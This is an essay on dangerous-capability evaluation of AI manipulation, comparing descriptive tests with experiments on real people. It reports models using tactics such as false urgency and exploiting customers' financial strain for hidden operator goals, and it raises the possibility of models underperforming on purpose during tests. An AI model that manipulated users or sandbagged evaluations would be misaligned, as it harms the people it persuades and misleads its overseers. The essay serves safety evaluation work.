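# Testing whether AI models can manipulate people, not just explain how manipulation works

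## What the evaluator is trying to measure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can influence the people who talk with them. Developers and government institutes now test how far that influence could go, including whether models can manipulate people, which means influencing them in ways that bypass or undermine their reasoning. One familiar tactic is false urgency, in which someone presses another person to decide before a deadline that does not exist. When an evaluator asks about this tactic, a model might define it correctly, explain why it works on people who fear losing a chance, and identify it in a sales email. Those answers are evidence that the model understands the tactic, but they don't show whether it can use the tactic successfully. A different model might talk with a person who has put off a purchase for weeks and invent a deadline that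 leads the person to pay that evening. If the person would not have paid otherwise, the payment is evidence that this model can manipulate people. An evaluator who wants to measure that ability but tests only knowledge has to assume that the two go together.

### Persuasion, manipulation and dangerous capability

Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. The paper defines a model's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's capacity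 to decide for themselves. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a speaker can also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by playing on guilt.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. If the client starts exercising, that change alone does not show which of the two caused it. Evaluators face the same problem when they find that a conversation with a model has changed someone's mind. The paper sets a firmer boundary on its scope, which includes a message that a user could copy and send to a voter but excludes general information about which persuasive strategies exist or how to manipulate.

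A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, usually run before release, of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for such tests and listed nine capabilities to look for. Their entry on persuasion and manipulation describes a model that is good at shaping people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and can convince people to do things they would not otherwise do. The entry does not mention naming tactics. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) described one-to-one dialogues in which models tried to persuade or deceive human participants, with mixed results. The risk analysis *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers persuasion and manipulation alongside risks such as cyber offence and self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself.

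In a descriptive test, the model names, explains or predicts manipulation but has nobody to influence. In an execution test, it must change the beliefs or behaviour of a target, which is a person or program that responds to it. Execution tests can measure efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much the target's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group that isn't exposed to the influence. Propensity is how often the model attempts manipulation under given instructions, and evaluators usually estimate it by counting manipulative cues in the model's output, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with human participants, measures the two separately because a model may attempt manipulation often but seldom succeed.

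Several groups need to know what a model could do to people. Developers need to know before release. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute need this information to advise on risk. Regulators in the European Union need it to apply the AI Act and a code of practice, which define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

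### Four kinds of evidence

Answers to questions about tactics are the weakest evidence of whether a model can manipulate people. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a test that relies on such answers. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe, want and intend. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about 525 written dialogues in which one character tries to persuade another. In one dialogue, Bob wants Alice to come on a botanical garden tour and stresses how rare the flowers are, while Alice would rather go shopping. The model must identify what Alice wants at this point, what Bob intends by his remark, which strategy he will use next and whether a given strategy is effective. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on predicting the next strategy, compared with 86.8% for people and 25% for guessing. It scored 97.6%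 on judging whether a strategy is effective, almost exactly the human figure.

Such scores show that a model can interpret a persuasion attempt that someone else wrote, but they are weak evidence that it could carry one out. Yu and colleagues call the strategy questions "application", and *DialToM* (2026), a related benchmark, goes further by having models forecast where a dialogue will go. These questions are closer to action than asking for a definition, but they are still descriptive because nobody responds to what the model says. The reluctant character in the source dialogues also ends up agreeing to the proposal or considering it, so the model never has to recover from a failed attempt.

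An evaluator gets closer to measuring the ability by having the model write a persuasive message and having a human or automated judge rate it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 619,600 single replies from 15 models. Each model played a company's chat assistant and answered a customer who had disclosed a difficulty, such as being short of money. In some conditions, the operator's instructions, which the customer never sees, included the goal of selling a particular option. Two language models then judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's difficulty as leverage. Among the nine open-source models, stating the goal openly in the instructions raised the share of replies that pushed it from 13.9% to 54.1%. Financial strain raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with matched messages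 from customers who said money was no issue.

This carefully measures propensity. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels that both judges agreed on, though the judges agreed with each other less about exploitation than about pushing. But the customers were templates, and nobody bought anything. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, which shows how it behaved under those instructions but not how well it would have done if it had tried.

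A judge's rating of a conversation can be a poor guide to how much the conversation changed someone's beliefs. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions pursued a hidden aim, and recorded each person's belief on a 100-point scale before and after. They then scored the transcripts with rating prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Almost none of the scores tracked the size of the change in belief, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them outright to predict the person's final belief (correlations of 0.38 to 0.46), but the predictions still missed by 14 to 17 points on average. Shen and colleagues point out that the older frameworks were built to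 spot tactics in text. The frameworks may do that well, but it is a mistake to treat their scores as measures of efficacy.

A simulated target is a program, usually another language model playing a person, that lets the evaluator watch how the model handles objections over several turns. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated targets, an AI judge reads both the model's private reasoning and what it says to the user, and scores each manipulative strategy from 0 to 10. The judge separately scores how well the user kept an independent judgement. Under the scoring rules, the judge is supposed to discount hesitation or a softened tone and count only a change in how the user understands the situation, perceives risk or reaches decisions. That rule is sensible for a human user, but here the judge has to find a change of mind in text from a program that may give way more or less easily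 than a person would. The test therefore shows how the model behaves when it meets resistance, but its effect on people has to be inferred.

The strongest evidence comes from having models talk with people and comparing those people's beliefs or actions with a control condition. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with political statements before and after. A control group let the researchers measure the effect directly. When they contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

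The evaluator has to decide whether to measure changes in people's opinions or in their actions, because the models that change opinions most may not be the ones that get most people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from 14,779 participants. People counted as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. Conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across 15 versions of the treatment in the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version raised support for the petition and how many signatures it produced. A correlation based on 15 points is imprecise, but a second study with eight strategies also found no significant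 link. An evaluator who records only opinions therefore has to infer the effect on behaviour.

It also leaves open whether the influence was manipulation. In the 2025 experiments, the most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. That sounds like rational persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants in a short study are also paid to stay, and the choices they make there have fairly low stakes.

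### What execution adds

Descriptive tests remain popular for good reasons. *PersuasiveToM* contains nearly 19,000 questions, and a developer can run all of them on every new version of a model without recruiting anyone. The developer can score the answers against a key and compare the results with chance and human performance. The test also harms nobody, whereas Shen and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval to deceive their participants and debriefed every one of them afterwards.

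The appeal also comes from a habit of thought: we expect people who can predict what somebody else will do to act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that we should not assume the same of language models. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. The chat version of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, it still fell 0.857 points per round short of the best possible play. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced that shortfall to 0.119. Riemer and colleagues call predicting a partner's behaviour literal theory of mind and adapting to the partner functional theory of mind, and they warn that strength in one does not imply strength in the other.

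Newer models can be better at reporting what a partner knows than at acting on it, or the reverse. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models household tasks in which each agent has private information, then scored whether they completed the task and whether they correctly answered questions about what a partner knew. On the harder tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. On the standard tasks, it answered 27.5% correctly and completed 39.2%. These figures do not transfer to manipulation, because the tasks were cooperative and the generator of the harder set drew more heavily on examples that current models had failed. But they do make it unsafe to infer how well a model acts on a partner's beliefs from how well it reports them.

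Manipulating someone takes several abilities beyond explaining how manipulation works, and one of them is learning about the target. In *PersuasiveToM*, GPT-4o identified the persuader's goal 98.8% of the time, but it identified the other character's shifting willingness only 50.1% of the time, against 84.6% for people. GPT-4o was given the transcript, whereas in a live conversation a model must also draw the information out and decide which parts matter. It is unclear how much this information helps. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring the model's arguments to information about the participant added less than half a percentage point on average. Those experiments dealt with political opinions, though, and the result may not hold where the model can find a personal weakness to exploit.

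In explaining why conversational AI poses a new kind of risk, El-Sayed and colleagues stress that a model can adapt after resistance, adjusting its approach to each reply. Two results give a rough idea of how much this helps. In the 2025 experiments, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. Some of that gain may come from the greater length of a conversation and the number of claims it can hold. The petition study offers a narrower comparison. Signing rose by 23.7 points when the model could choose and combine strategies as the conversation went on, against 21.2 for the best single strategy. Adaptation may therefore help, but its advantage was modest in short conversations with fairly willing people.

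Timing is harder to isolate. A model that can list the right tactics may still use them at the wrong moment. For example, it may invent a deadline before the other person wants what is on offer, when a deadline has little effect. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) includes a dataset of 504 persuasion dialogues. Most of them open with some resistance, and the mix of strategies changes between the early and late stages.

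The model must also pursue its goal over many turns without revealing it. Shevlane and colleagues list the skills this requires under other headings. Deception includes predicting how a lie will affect a person and keeping track of what to withhold, and long-horizon planning includes adjusting a plan when something unexpected gets in the way. Current experiments barely test this component. The 2025 political conversations averaged about nine minutes, and the petition conversations averaged about seven. El-Sayed and colleagues worry about influence that builds up over long periods in steps too small to notice, which a test lasting a few minutes cannot detect, even if it involves real people and real signatures.

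## Testing explanation and execution side by side

To learn whether a model can influence people as well as it can explain influence, an evaluator has to test both abilities in the same model, on tasks that are as similar as possible. MindGames, a persuasion game that researchers introduced in 2025 and extended in February 2026, is a good place to start. In most persuasion studies, researchers can't tell whether a model succeeded because it understood the person or because it had a stock of good arguments. MindGames helps separate the two by controlling what the persuader knows about the target.

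### Planning with theory of mind

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, argue that a correct answer doesn't prove the child understands that Sally acts on her belief, because the child could be relying on the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The child also only watches Sally and never has to change what Sally believes.

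Moore and colleagues test planning theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants and then use that knowledge to change what they do. For example, a person who wants a friend to go vegan might first find out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or has little time to cook, and then choose an argument to suit. Riemer and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment also separated prediction from action, but there the model only had to respond to its partner's next move, whereas a persuader has to change it.

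### How the game works

A persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals, such as three plans for school lunches. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three things, which in the lunch scenario are the school's budget, the students' choice of meals and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and has eight messages of up to 300 characters each to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the facts and has its own likes and dislikes.

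Moore and colleagues used a program to generate games that meet three conditions. At the start, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns all four facts it lacks, it switches to the remaining proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either.

The table below shows an invented game that meets these conditions. This target likes all three things, so it counts an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1, ignores any fact it doesn't know, and picks the proposal with the highest total. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A.

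| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Total at the start | Total after two facts | Total with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (unknown) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | −1 (unknown) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, C leads with a total of 1. If the persuader mentions that A would help the school's budget, A ties with C, but the automated target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie, so it stays with C. The persuader also has to mention that C would harm animal welfare, which lowers C's total to 0 and puts A in the lead. The persuader should then stop, because disclosing the two missing facts about B would raise B's total to 2 and make the target switch to B. A persuader therefore loses if it says nothing, only praises its own proposal, or tells the target everything.

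The right facts to share also depend on what the target values. If this target disliked increases in the school's budget, hearing that A would increase it would push the target further from A. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's values and the five facts the target knows, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither, so it has to ask the target what it knows and likes, judge when it has learned enough, and then pick its facts.

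A persuader that discloses facts at random will sometimes win by luck. Of the nine facts, two help, two do harm and five make no difference, and Moore and colleagues count a random attempt as a win if both helpful facts come out and neither harmful one does. For *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts on every draw. The bracket is the chance of including both helpful facts when drawing from the other seven. Disclosing more raises the chance of revealing both helpful facts but also of revealing a harmful one, and the product peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures. Chance performance is therefore far below the one in three that a choice among three proposals would suggest. This benchmark covers only random disclosure, and a simple rule of thumb might beat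 it without any reasoning about the target's mind.

### Three kinds of target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Each target was a rational bot, a person playing an assigned role, or a person acting on their own values. In the table of results, "Questions" means questions about what the target knows or values, and the last two columns are averages per game in the hidden condition.

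| Target | Persuader | Games analysed (revealed, hidden) | Success, revealed | Success, hidden | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | about 200, about 200 | 65% | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | People | 199, 202 | 22% | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People in assigned roles | o3 | 35, 43 | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People in assigned roles | People | 62, 44 | 35% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
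| People with their own values | o3 | 18, 23 | 94% | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 48, 57 | 54% | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The rational bot always chose the proposal with the highest total based on the facts it had. GPT-4o classified each incoming message as disclosing a fact or asking a question, and the bot gave a scripted reply. It answered questions truthfully and treated whatever it was told as true, but it never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. Against this bot, o3 won 65% of games in the revealed condition and 6% in the hidden condition, which is no better than chance. People won 22% of games in the revealed condition and 29% in the hidden condition.

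The human results come from 124 participants in the 2025 study. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the messages were too short, the turns too quick or the dialogue unfinished. They also reran the revealed condition after an error, so the two human conditions did not run at the same time. This matters little for the main comparison, because the gap between 22% and 29% was not statistically significant and o3's drop of 59 points was far larger. Participants' results varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

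Judging by the counts, o3 may have lost in the hidden condition because it asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts, even though disclosing two of them could make it lose. In the 2025 study, an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, also disclosed more than people did, averaging 2.3 facts in its first message against their 0.5. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview told the target so much that no later message could persuade the target. This almost never happened when it could see the target's knowledge and values.

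For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people. Those who played the target received assigned values and a $1 bonus if they chose the proposal that best fit those values. Of 413 games, the researchers dropped 47 that the players didn't finish and 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184. In the hidden condition, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that o3 was better than people at persuading in this condition. But o3 performed well above chance, and it no longer did clearly worse than people, as it had when the target was a bot. In the revealed condition, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and people 35%, a significant difference.

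o3 did this while asking the target almost nothing. To see whether it was choosing its facts better, Moore and colleagues took the facts disclosed in each game and worked out what the rational bot would have chosen. The bot would have sided with o3 in only 2% of the hidden games, and it would have sided with the human persuaders just as rarely. Most of the persuasion in these games therefore worked on people in ways that would have failed with the bot.

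Some of o3's success in the role-play may have come easily, because when two proposals tied, a person could go along with the persuader without being worse off, while the bot stuck to its first choice. People almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. For example, a target in the table above that moves from C to A is better off, even though the persuader has kept it from finding out that B is better still. The role-play results are good evidence that o3 can persuade people, but they don't show that it talked people into bad decisions.

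The third experiment had 79 participants, and those who played the target acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. Across both conditions, o3 succeeded in 66% of games and human persuaders in 45%. These figures are uncertain because they come from few games. The researchers collected 422 games but dropped 52 that players didn't finish and 224 in which the target's first choice did not match the survey answers. Of the remaining 146, o3 was the persuader in only 41. In the revealed condition, it won 17 of 18 games (94%). In the hidden condition, its lead over people, 43% to 37%, was again not significant, although it became significant when Moore and colleagues restored the excluded games.

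Targets who decide by their own values can change what they care about as well as what they know. They can also respond to details that the game didn't supply. In one published dialogue about ocean energy, o3 had information only about how each proposal would affect energy production, marine ecosystems and coastal economies. But it told the participant that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and the participant ended up choosing its proposal. One dialogue isn't enough to establish how much such details contributed, but they would not have changed the bot's totals.

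Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their own check gives this little support. After controlling for the persuader and the condition, they found that the number of distinct facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people, and that longer messages in the role-play were associated with less success.

### What the gap means for a descriptive score

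When o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, it worked out which facts would change the target's choice 65% of the time. Tests of predicting minds measure a similar ability. An evaluator who saw only that result might have expected o3 to do well when this information was hidden, but its success rate fell to 6%. That lower figure alone might have suggested that o3 was a poor persuader, yet it persuaded people easily. A score for reasoning about minds can therefore overstate a model's ability to plan influence, or make the model look harmless when it can already change people's choices.

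Moore and colleagues think different kinds of theory of mind explain the results. On their account, people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 has learned which persuasive moves tend to go with which situations. They admit that the results don't settle this and give several other explanations. One is working memory, because a persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information. This probably limited the human players, but it seems less likely to explain o3's failure, because o3 handled the same nine facts well in the revealed condition. Trouble planning over several steps is more plausible, since only the hidden condition requires a persuader to gather information before using it.

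Another possible explanation is that the bot was an unnatural partner. People in conversation say what they want without being asked and ask about what they don't know, and a model trained on human conversation may depend on that help. But this help can't be the full explanation. If people had simply given o3 the information it needed to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too. The facts o3 gave people would almost never have done so.

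The third concern is that GPT-4o may have misclassified messages, so that the bot did not register a fact or question. A human rater checked 74 messages and agreed with GPT-4o about disclosures in 89% of them and about questions in 95%. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages that disclosed something. These errors add noise, but the same classifier ran in both conditions, so the errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to 6%.

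Changing the instructions also affected performance. In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview on several variants of the hidden condition. Hinting that it could ask questions did not help. Showing it an example of a perfectly played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%, and making it choose from a menu of actions, including asking the target what it knew or liked, raised the rate to 80%. These figures are rough because each variant had only 20 games, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had asked the questions. Low scores in the hidden condition may reflect a failure to start asking questions as much as an inability to reason about another mind. A model that underperformed on purpose could also produce this pattern.

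MindGames measures how well a model reasons about minds rather than what it knows about manipulation tactics. o3 was not asked to identify false urgency or explain why guilt works, and the bot was immune to both. A persuader wins against the bot by disclosing some true facts and withholding others, which can mislead but is only a small part of manipulation. MindGames therefore shows that a model can persuade people despite failing a test of planning around their beliefs and values, but it doesn't show whether a model that knows a tactic can use it. The results also come from 2024 and 2025 models, and no repeat with a 2026 model has surfaced.

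### The same task as a question and as an action

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave six models tasks in which the aim was to make a character believe something without conversation. The model could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects. For instance, to make a hotel guest falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could put the clock there while the guest watches, send the guest out and then take the clock away. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the events produced the same beliefs and answered a question about each part of the goal. It passed only if every answer was right.

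On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the models ranked very differently on the question and action versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions but achieved the goal in only 34% of the action versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both passed 81% of the question versions and achieved the goal in 48% and 36% of the action versions, respectively. GPT-5 had the lowest question score of the four, at 77%, and by far the highest action score, at 80%.

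GPT-5's answers also poorly predicted which tasks it could carry out. It failed the question version of 102 tasks but achieved the goal in 74 of them when it had to act. The common assumption that questions are an easier version of the same test therefore did not hold for this model. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that tasks calling for action may be easier because companies increasingly train models to act as agents.

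This study's great strength is its matched tasks, and a test of manipulation could match tasks in the same way. Its content is further from manipulation than that of MindGames. The study shows that a model can arrange what someone sees, but not that it could get a reluctant person to agree to anything, because the characters go wherever the model sends them, have no wishes of their own and never argue.

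Shen and colleagues studied something closer to manipulation, but with few models. GPT-4o was the only persuader in their main experiment, and in a smaller replication with 115 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted beliefs by almost the same amount on average. Two models with nearly equal effects are not enough to tell whether models that are better at recognising tactics are also better at changing people's beliefs. No study found so far tests the same group of models both on their knowledge of manipulation tactics and on using those tactics on people.

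### A matched test of manipulation tactics

A side-by-side study would hold the tactic, the model and the scenario constant and change only what the model has to do. Suppose the tactic is false urgency and the scenario is a choice between two fictional subscription plans. Each participant picks a plan at the start and can change it before the session ends. The evaluator asks the model to explain false urgency, to write a message that uses it, and to use it in a conversation.

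For the explanation test, the model reads short dialogues about the two plans and identifies anyone who is being manipulative and the tactic they are using. *CLAIM* (2025) uses similar questions, with a fixed list of tactics, to analyse manipulation in courtroom dialogues. Some of the dialogues should contain a real deadline, so that a model can't score well by calling every deadline manipulative. Explanation involves more than recognition, so the model should also explain why the tactic might work on the person in the dialogue and predict whether that person will change plans. Transcripts from the conversation test, with the participant's final choice removed, can supply these dialogues. The evaluator can then check the prediction against what the participant chose, without relying on another model's opinion.

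In the message test, the model receives a short description of a participant and writes one message that uses false urgency to promote the other plan. The participant reads it and makes a final choice. A comparison group reads a neutral message of the same length about the same plan. The evaluator should measure the readers' choices rather than have a judge rate how persuasive the message sounds, so that the result can be compared directly with the result of a conversation.

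The conversation test gives the model the same description and instruction, but the participant can reply, object or change the subject. People may change their minds after discussing a choice for a few minutes, even if nobody is trying to influence them, so the control group needs a conversation too. Akbulut and colleagues used a suitable control in their dialogues with simulated participants. They told the model to help the participant decide and gave it no side to take. In both tests that involve participants, the result is the share who switch plans minus the share who switch in that test's control group.

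This design can also include the condition that makes MindGames valuable. For half of the participants, the model gets their answers to a short survey about money, time and what they want from a subscription. For the other half, it gets no answers and has to obtain this information by asking. If the tactic works only when the model has the survey answers, the model can use information about a person but is poor at obtaining it. In the message test, the model cannot ask questions, so the half without survey answers shows how well a generic message works.

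Testing one tactic in one scenario would reveal little about manipulation in general. *CogManip* offers a broader grid of 15 strategies and 5 kinds of scenario. When models chose their own strategies, they seldom used most of them, and nine of the 15 averaged below 1 on the paper's 10-point scale. The instructions therefore have to name the tactic being tested, or it may rarely appear. Models also mixed strategies, using more than five per dialogue on average in dialogues about life planning, consumer advice and civic participation. A conversation meant to test false urgency might succeed because of flattery, so someone has to code every transcript for the tactics that actually appear.

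The model version, the settings and the description of the tactic should be the same in all three tests. Each test should also start in a fresh session, so that explaining a tactic doesn't prepare the model to use it. The evaluator should count refusals separately, because a model may readily explain false urgency but decline to use it, and scoring that as a failed attempt would confuse unwillingness with inability. The evaluator should also decide before the study which participants to leave out, and leave out as few as possible. Moore and colleagues' rule was reasonable for a game with a correct first choice, but it excluded more than half of their data. The subscription scenario has no wrong first choice, so the analysis can include everyone who finishes.

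The explanation and execution results will not share a scale, so subtracting a 10-point rise in switching from a score of 80% on the explanation questions would be meaningless. The evaluator can instead ask whether the models that explain a tactic best also use it best, and whether each model is most effective with the tactics it explains best. Both comparisons need many combinations of model, tactic and scenario, because with only a few, the rankings could differ by chance.

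If a model explains false urgency well and its written messages work, but its conversations do no better than the control conversations, it probably handles replies badly. The transcripts should show whether it gave up at the first objection or invented its deadline too early. If the conversations work and the messages don't, the model may be adapting to what people say, or it may just have had more time to make its case. To check this, the evaluator could send another group several messages from the model without letting them reply. The most worrying result would be a model that changes people's choices with a tactic it cannot explain, because a developer who relied on descriptive tests would have had no warning before releasing it.

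## Deciding what counts as successful manipulation

Suppose a model talks with people about two subscription plans, and 45% of them choose the plan that the evaluator told it to promote. This figure alone can't show whether the model manipulated anyone. Some of these people might have chosen the same plan after reading a leaflet, and others may have been persuaded by a good argument. A comparison group can account for the people a leaflet would have persuaded, but it is harder to separate manipulation from good argument, and even careful experiments have left that question open.

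Akbulut and colleagues give the fullest example of how to choose outcomes and comparison groups. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies in each country covered public policy, finance and health.

### From a changed opinion to a payment

All nine studies followed the same sequence. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. They then learned more about the topic, either by chatting with the model for at least five exchanges or by turning over information cards. Afterwards they gave their opinion again, and the researchers offered them two ways to act on it. One was a commitment in principle, which cost nothing, and the other meant giving up or risking part of a bonus payment.

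| Domain | Opinion given before and after | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to discuss the portfolio with a professional adviser | Stake some or all of an extra bonus ($1 in the US) on the chosen split |
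| Health | Preference between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up some or all of a bonus for a trial of three to seven days |

The study includes the later steps because people can easily change a stated opinion. A participant might move a slider to please the researchers, but is less likely to give up money for that reason. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but during the study participants had reason to think their choices had real consequences. The researchers explained this to them afterwards.

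These actions can still be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who asks to discuss a portfolio with an adviser may be committed to it, or may have doubts and want a second opinion. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so signing it shows that people will act on their current opinion, whatever led them to it.

Akbulut and colleagues also divided changes of opinion into two outcomes. If a participant started on the opposite side from the model, the researchers checked whether the final answer had crossed the midpoint of 50, which they call a flip in belief. If the participant started on the model's side or exactly at 50, they checked whether the opinion had become stronger. Separating these outcomes makes sense because winning over an opponent is different from encouraging a supporter, but it discards the size of the change. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip,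 while moving from 5 to 45 counts as no change. An evaluator who uses these outcomes should also report the average movement on the scale.

### What the model had to beat

The researchers divided the participants about equally among three groups. In the tactics group, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. In the goal-only group, the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to manipulate and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The control group read the cards and did not interact with the model.

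The cards were one-sided too. A participant in a policy study read six arguments for the policy or six against it, and a participant in a finance study read three cards in favour of one fund and three against the other. This makes the comparison fairer, because a model could have beaten balanced cards just by leaving out the other side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what the model added to a one-sided case.

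Comparing the chat with a set of cards doesn't show which feature of the model made the difference. A chat can answer a participant's questions and may hold their attention for longer. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the model's success in finance, where the conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, part of the measured effect would come from better understanding rather than manipulation.

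The researchers report each effect as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 45% of people switch subscription plans after talking with a model and 30% switch after reading cards. The odds ratio is

(0.45 / 0.55) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) = 0.82 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.9

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. Now suppose that the evaluator writes more convincing cards, and 40% of their readers switch:

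(0.45 / 0.55) ÷ (0.40 / 0.60) = 0.82 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.2

The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.2, although the second model influenced exactly as many people as the first. A reader who saw only the ratios might conclude that the second model was safer.

An odds ratio also differs from the ratio between the shares of people who switched. In the first example, the odds ratio is 1.9, but the model's share is 1.5 times that of the cards. The same odds ratio could describe a rise from 2% to just under 4%, which would matter much less to someone who wants to know how many people a model can sway in one conversation. Evaluators should always report the raw percentages for each group next to the odds ratio to prevent these misunderstandings.

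### Results in three domains

The table shows where Akbulut and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the groups, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Both model groups above the cards | Tactics group highest, then goal-only, then cards | Goal-only group below the cards |
| Flipped belief | Both model groups above the cards | Both model groups above the cards | Tactics group above the other two |
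| Commitment in principle | Both model groups above the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference | Both model groups above the cards | No significant difference |

The model did best in finance, where it changed opinions and got more people to stake their bonus. In the policy studies, it changed opinions and gained signatures but did not significantly increase donations. An evaluator who recorded only petitions would have missed the effect in finance, and one who recorded only money would have missed the effect in policy. No single outcome is best to measure, so the evaluator should decide before the study which one corresponds to the harm of interest, with money the obvious choice for fraud.

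Health was the weakest domain, and the model that had only a hidden goal strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. The cards were unusually effective in the health studies, and a strong control lowers the odds ratio, as in the example of the 40% who switched. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is bad at influencing people's decisions about their health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were so effective because of their wording. They presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, the finance cards as the views of analysts and the policy cards as summaries of search results, and participants may have found other customers more convincing.

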